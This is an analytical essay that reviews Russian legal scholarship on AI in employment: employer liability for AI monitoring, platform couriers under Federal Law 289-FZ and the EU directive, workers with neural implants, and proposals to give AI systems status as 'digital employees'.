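Filipova's most unusual forecast is that employers who monitor workers with AI will become liable for harm even when the worker was at fault. The idea comes from a 2020 article by María Aguilar del Castillo in a Spanish-language labor law journal. The argument is that predictive software can calculate the risk of an accident in advance, so the employer could have prevented it and should not escape liability by blaming the worker's mistake.

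The argument has some appeal. If a system warns that an exhausted forklift driver is likely to crash and the manager sends him out anyway, the driver's error should not excuse the company. But "could have predicted" also covers much weaker warnings. Suppose a warehouse has 10,000 shifts and 10 accidents a year, and its software flags 8 of the 10 accident shifts along with 5 percent of the safe ones, or about 500. The company would have to stop about 508 shifts to prevent 8 accidents, yet after each of those accidents, an ignored warning would still make the company look at fault.

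The proposal might also have only a modest effect for injured workers in Russia. Compulsory insurance already pays workers hurt on the job, even when they were careless, and gross negligence can reduce the monthly payments by at most 25 percent. Removing that reduction when the employer uses AI would help some injured workers, but not greatly. The proposal would matter more for damage to property or harm to customers, where the worker might otherwise have to pay part of the cost.

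The extra liability would also give employers a reason not to install the software, even if it would have prevented injuries. Employers who already have it would want to collect more data on sleep, health and mood to avoid missing a warning, which Filipova's privacy limits are supposed to prevent. A narrower rule would make employers liable only when the system gave a specific warning and they had a reasonable chance to act on it. That would cover the forklift driver without requiring the company to predict everything.

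### Mandatory rules and agreement

Nearly all these proposals add prohibitions or duties, and Filipova has more recently worried about the consequences of adding them. The contents page of the *Journal of Russian Law* (2026) lists her article as *Artificial Intelligence as a Technology Affecting the Relationship Between Private and Public Law…*. The article is about the balance between private-law principles and the public-law principles that the state imposes on both sides.

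Filipova argues that AI gives employers more power and that lawmakers respond with more mandatory rules to restore the balance. If this continues, the employment contract will lose its central place and labor law will become a branch of public law. To prevent this, she would bring platform workers under labor law, make the terms of employment contracts more individual, and recognize workers' right to use AI assistants. She also expects AI to provide new tools for the law.

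This changes the emphasis of her earlier call for restrictions but does not contradict it. In 2020 and 2022, she was concerned that employers would have too much freedom, and now she is also concerned that the state will leave too little. The two positions are compatible if the law sets a minimum and lets people bargain above it. The Labor Code already works this way, because under Article 9 a contract may not give workers less protection than the law does. A worker and an employer could agree on evening contact hours or on deleting recordings after a week. Emotion recognition is a poor subject for bargaining, since anyone who badly wants the job will agree to it.

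Individual contracts also bring back the problem they are meant to solve, because an employer with a detailed profile may know how likely a worker is to leave and what pay rise would keep her, while she knows nothing comparable about the company. Kursova (2026), in *Labor law in the AI era*, warns that AI may deepen the imbalance in contractual power between employer and worker. She sees labor law moving toward a risk-based approach, in which rules become stricter as the possible harm grows. This approach seems a better answer to Filipova's worry than individual bargaining, since it would keep mandatory rules for dismissal and health data and leave more room for agreement about scheduling software.

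Her most original suggestion is a right to an AI assistant, which could reduce the imbalance a little. A worker could use one to check a contract, record overtime or challenge a rating. But an assistant supplied by the employer may collect everything the worker asks, including questions about how to complain. A worker who brings her own may give a software company her employer's trade secrets. The right would need mandatory rules about who can see those conversations.

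## Who should count as a worker or an employer?

Most of the protections discussed so far cover only employees, so a company can avoid them by using workers who are not employees. In 2020, Filipova gave taxi drivers who work through apps as an example of people who are workers in practice but lack labor law's guarantees. She agreed with researchers who thought platform workers deserved at least better working conditions and collective protection, and she expected legislation within a few years. Germany and Sweden had already extended some labor rules to dependent self-employed people, and American courts could rule that a particular relationship was employment.

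The problem affects far fewer people than Filipova's article suggested. Its figure of more than half of all workers came from an overview of non-standard employment, which also includes part-time, temporary and agency work. The International Labour Organization puts platform work alone at 3 to 5 percent. Tomashevski and Filipova also cite official surveys, which range from 0.5 percent of employment in Chile to 4 percent in the Philippines, and Russia's statistics agency, which put the Russian share at 4.6 percent in 2023, or about 3.4 million people. Nadezhda Chernykh, who heads the labor law department at Kutafin Moscow State Law University and wrote *The Federal Law on the Platform Economy*, cites an estimate that platforms are the main job of 1.8 to 2.8 million Russians. She also cites a labor ministry forecast of 25 percent of the working-age population by 2030. That forecast deserves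 some caution because it would take roughly fivefold growth in seven years, but a few million people are enough to justify a law.

Filipova was slow to examine platform work in depth. Tomashevski, who later became her co-author, criticized her 2021 monograph for this lack of depth, noting that platform work was already a leading topic at international labor law conferences. Begishev and Tomashevski repeated the criticism almost word for word in 2025, but the 2026 paper addresses much of it.

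### When is a courier an employee?

In that paper, Tomashevski and Filipova say that platform work can count as employment if a person does it systematically, receives regular pay through a particular platform and so depends on it economically, and works under some algorithmic control by the operator or its partner. A courier who works 50 hours a week through one delivery app, earns nearly all his income there and gets fewer orders when his rating falls would meet all three conditions. A teacher who delivers food on two Saturdays a month works under the same algorithm but does not depend on the income, so her deliveries would probably not count as employment.

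Someone who splits 50 hours between two apps is harder to classify, because the test has no minimum hours or share of income. According to Chernykh, Russian labor inspectors already use such a threshold, treating it as a warning sign when a self-employed person has worked with one company for more than three months and gets over 90 percent of their income from it. A threshold would make the test easier to apply, though some companies would then keep people just below it.

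For Tomashevski and Filipova, the employer is the person or company that runs the platform, or a partner business that takes the courier on. It cannot be the app, because software has no legal capacity and so cannot sign a contract or owe wages. Courts that recognize employment often choose the partner, which can leave the courier with a claim against a small firm while the operator sets his pay and controls his account. Jeremias Prassl and Martin Risak proposed a "functional" concept of the employer, which looks at who hires and dismisses, who receives the work, who provides work and pay, and who manages the business. The paper describes this concept but does not adopt it. Under this concept, if the partner paid the courier and the operator cut off his account, the partner would owe any missing wages and the operator would be responsible for the cutoff. The functional concept fits the way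 delivery apps operate better than a search for a single employer.

Not all Russian labor lawyers want to extend the code. In *Platform work and the changing of definitions of employee and employer* (2022), Tatyana Korshunova and Oksana Motsnaya object that employees by definition submit to an employer's authority, while platform workers choose their own hours. They suggest a middle category, the "dependent self-employed", with rights to rest, a minimum wage, sick pay and union membership. The objection is stronger for the teacher than for the full-time courier. Companies could also be tempted to move existing employees into the middle category, because it would be cheaper than employment.

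Korshunova and Motsnaya nevertheless criticize how Russian courts have handled these cases. In November 2019 the Moscow City Court rejected a driver's claim that he was an employee of Yandex Taxi, relying on his contract for access to the service and his declaration that he was self-employed. It did not examine who set his schedule and prices, or whether he could refuse orders. The UK Supreme Court considered such facts in 2021 and found that Uber's drivers were "workers", who have fewer rights than employees under British law. The test in the 2026 paper would help only if Russian judges examined these facts too.

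### Russia's platform law

Lawmakers chose civil law in Federal Law 289-FZ of 31 July 2025. The law was scheduled to take effect on 1 October 2026, according to Iraida Semyonova (2025) in *Legal Framework of Platform Employment in Russia*. She and Chernykh both wrote before that date, so they judge the law's text rather than its results.

Under this law, a self-employed courier signs a civil contract with the operator. He has no work schedule, is paid per order, and has no right to the weekly days off or leave that employees receive. He may refuse orders without penalty, except during hours he has voluntarily booked, when the operator can impose the penalties in his contract and disconnect him for refusing. Chernykh cites this rule as evidence that the courier's independence is limited. A courier who needs a steady income will probably book most of his hours, so he may rarely be able to refuse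 an order without penalty.

Chernykh argues that article 15 of the law is mainly meant to rule out any finding of employment, while other articles contain rules taken from labor law. The operator must monitor the courier's maximum working time when the job involves a source of danger such as a vehicle. The operator only has to inform the courier about limits on physical loads, whereas an employer has to organize the work so that nobody exceeds them. If the courier exceeds the limits and gets hurt, it is unclear under the law who pays.

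It also requires operators to limit systematic, prolonged work for a single customer, under criteria the government sets for particular sectors. This seems to address the wrong kind of dependence. A courier who delivers for 40 restaurants through one app may never reach the limit for any of them, yet he depends entirely on the app.

Semyonova views the law much more favorably. She thinks lawmakers did everything they could to balance the interests of workers, operators and the state, although she criticizes them for applying the same rules to very different kinds of platform. She welcomes the insurance provisions, which require operators to give some advantage to couriers who voluntarily join the pension and sick-pay schemes, and allow operators to reimburse these couriers' contributions. But the law does not specify the advantage or require reimbursement, so a courier with little money to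 spare is likely to go uninsured.

The European Union took a different approach in its platform work directive, which has been in force since December 2024. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Tomashevski and Filipova concentrate on its rules for algorithms, but the more important rule for a worker's status is its presumption of employment:

| | Employee in Russia | Courier under Law 289-FZ | Courier under the EU directive |
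|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Employment contract | Civil-law contract | Employee by presumption if the facts show control, unless the platform proves otherwise |
| Rest | Weekly days off and paid leave | Neither, though operators monitor hours in some work | National labor law, if he is an employee |
| Losing the work | Dismissal only on a legal ground | Disconnection under the contract, with a complaint procedure | A human decides and gives reasons, even if he is self-employed |

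The directive defines a platform as a person or company, not as software. This explains an apparent contradiction in the 2026 paper, which says that a platform can be an employer under the directive and then denies that platforms in general are employers.

Chernykh would add a chapter on platform workers to the Labor Code, with special rules on hours, rest and safety. She discusses the legal scholar D. A. Novikov's idea of "connection time", which would adapt working time to apps. Suppose a courier stays logged in for ten hours, spends six of them delivering and earns 3,000 rubles. He makes 500 rubles an hour if only deliveries count, but 300 if waiting counts too, so the effect of a minimum wage or a limit on hours depends on whether waiting counts. A special chapter could settle this without giving him a fixed schedule. Chernykh's proposal is close to what Filipova wants, and more specific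 than anything Filipova herself has proposed for platforms.

### Workers with neural implants

Filipova would also create a special status for people with complex neural implants, meaning devices that might let a worker see infrared light, handle very hot or cold objects, or connect directly to machinery. Cochlear implants, which restore hearing, need no new rules in her view. In the 2020 article, she gives two reasons for the special status. The same technology can restore a lost ability or add a new one, which makes discrimination hard to identify. The implant may also endanger colleagues if someone hacks it, or record confidential information about them.

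Tomashevski and Filipova turn this into a list of rights and duties. Such workers could always keep their devices unless the devices were illegal or dangerous to others. They would control the devices themselves, and employers could not discriminate against them for having one. In return, they would have to avoid endangering people with the devices and keep private any information the devices collect about others.

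The right to keep the device is probably the most useful. If an employer pays for an implant and the worker resigns two years later, nobody should be able to demand it back or switch it off. The duties are less specific to people with implants, since a worker with camera glasses can record colleagues just as easily. A rule about recording at work would cover both, and would not require anyone to disclose an implant to claim a status. Filipova leaves open how complex a device must be to qualify. She also asks, without answering, whether the wearer, the manufacturer or the scientists who designed it would be liable if a person with a prosthetic arm dropped a child.

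Lawmakers probably have time to decide how to treat enhanced workers. In 2019, Filipova expected leading digital countries to have the regulation of such workers on their agenda within five to seven years, or by 2026. The 2026 paper cites an estimate that devices that enhance cognition will take about 15 years to become widespread, though developers expect it to take about half as long. Its main example of current progress is a Neuralink patient registry, opened in April 2025, for people with paralysis of all four limbs. Protecting these people from ordinary disability discrimination is much more urgent than passing a law on enhanced workers.

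### Digital employees and digital employers

People with implants are already subjects of labor law. In their two papers, Filipova and Tomashevski also consider parties that are not people. They describe a "digital employment relationship" that differs from the classical one in its parties, object and content, as a growing share of work moves into virtual space.

The 2026 paper defines a digital employee as an AI system with agency, and in future with legal subjectivity (the capacity to hold rights and duties), that performs work tasks automatically. It is autonomous, has intellectual abilities comparable to a human's, can work continuously for long periods, and cooperates easily with people and other AI systems. The authors think the closest existing technology is an embodied virtual agent, which acts with some independence, unlike an avatar that a person controls. Until the law recognizes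 digital employees, they are at most "quasi-subjects", which act somewhat like parties without full legal subjectivity. The authors also do not rule out digital trade unions.

A digital employer is a company or platform that has fully automated hiring, management and pay. This definition covers two cases that need different treatment. A company with no human managers is still a company, so it can already employ people and owe them wages. The law would need a new kind of legal person only if an app itself became the employer. It is unclear what workers would gain from that, since they would probably prefer to sue the company that owns the app.

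### From ability to legal subjectivity

Tomashevski and Filipova argue that AI systems are becoming more autonomous and taking over more intellectual work. They consider abilities comparable to a human's a key condition for legal subjectivity, and experts think AI could reach that level in about five years. If lawmakers then gave some systems subjectivity in civil law, they argue, labor law would come next, because these systems already "work" beside people.

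The five-year premise does not look far-fetched, and it is not the argument's weak point. The authors submitted the paper in August 2025, so the five years end in 2030. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, also expect some form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by around 2030 or sooner. Both, however, have a stake in the technology.

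The argument is weakest where it moves from an AI system's abilities to its rights. Employees have a right to wages because they need to live on them, and to rest because they get tired. An AI system may write better contracts than a lawyer without needing wages or rest. The 2026 paper includes long continuous operation in its definition of a digital employee, which is a good reason not to give it a right to rest.

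Filipova's earlier work suggests self-awareness as a better criterion. *Artificial intelligence, robot and neurotechnologies* (2024) describes strong AI as self-aware and says that existing models compare to it roughly as the first forms of life compare to humans. If a system were aware of itself and could suffer, there would be a reason to protect it. But forecasts of AGI are mostly about what systems can do, and a system could do those things without being aware of anything. The 2026 paper treats strong AI and AGI as the same thing, so it uses forecasts about ability to date a conclusion that also depends on awareness.

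The authors' partial reply is that legislation can use a legal fiction. Companies have no minds, yet the law lets them own property and sign contracts because this is useful. The comparison supports a digital employer better than a digital employee. A company can hire people, but it doesn't need annual leave, and under Russian law only human beings can be employees. If usefulness justifies the fiction, human-level ability is also irrelevant, and the authors would have to show what problem the new status solves.

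Liability is one possible reason to give AI systems legal status. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic person" for complex robots, partly so that robots could bear responsibility for harm. Tomashevski and Filipova expect that once some AI systems become quasi-subjects, liability will be divided between the system and the company that benefits from it. Suppose an AI purchasing agent causes a supplier a loss of 5 million rubles and a court assigns half the liability to the agent. If the agent owns nothing, the supplier cannot recover that 2.5 million. The company could give the agent a fund to pay from, but this amounts to insurance, which the law can require without treating the agent as a person.

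Filipova described that option in 2019, when she reported a proposal to pay a percentage of the gains from robots into a compensation fund. She also described a more conservative approach, which holds the person who put the robot into operation responsible. Critics said this approach would slow robotics down. Either approach gives the injured party someone to claim from, which divided liability does not guarantee. Begishev and Tomashevski noted in 2025 that her textbook on AI regulation still left the basis of liability for robots' actions unclear.

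Other lawyers have disagreed about this for years. Horst Eidenmüller of Oxford thought that smart robots should be able to own property and make contracts. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, whom Filipova lists among the opponents, warned that people could use artificial legal persons to escape liability. A 2016 study for the European Parliament also opposed legal subjectivity for robots, on the grounds that the law should not equate natural and artificial intelligence. Filipova reports that later EU documents moved away from a separate status for robots after criticism. For labor law, the objection about liability seems the most serious, because an employer that could blame a digital manager for an unlawful dismissal would have a reason to appoint one.

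The authors' most general reply is that they are only opening a debate, although Filipova and Tomashevski had proposed new legislative norms in the 2025 paper. This is probably not a change of mind, because the journal accepted the "2026" paper in October 2025, five weeks before the 2025 paper came out. Perhaps they mean that lawmakers should add such norms once AI has reached the required level. If so, the proposal needs a condition that a legislator could check, and "human-level ability" is too vague for that.
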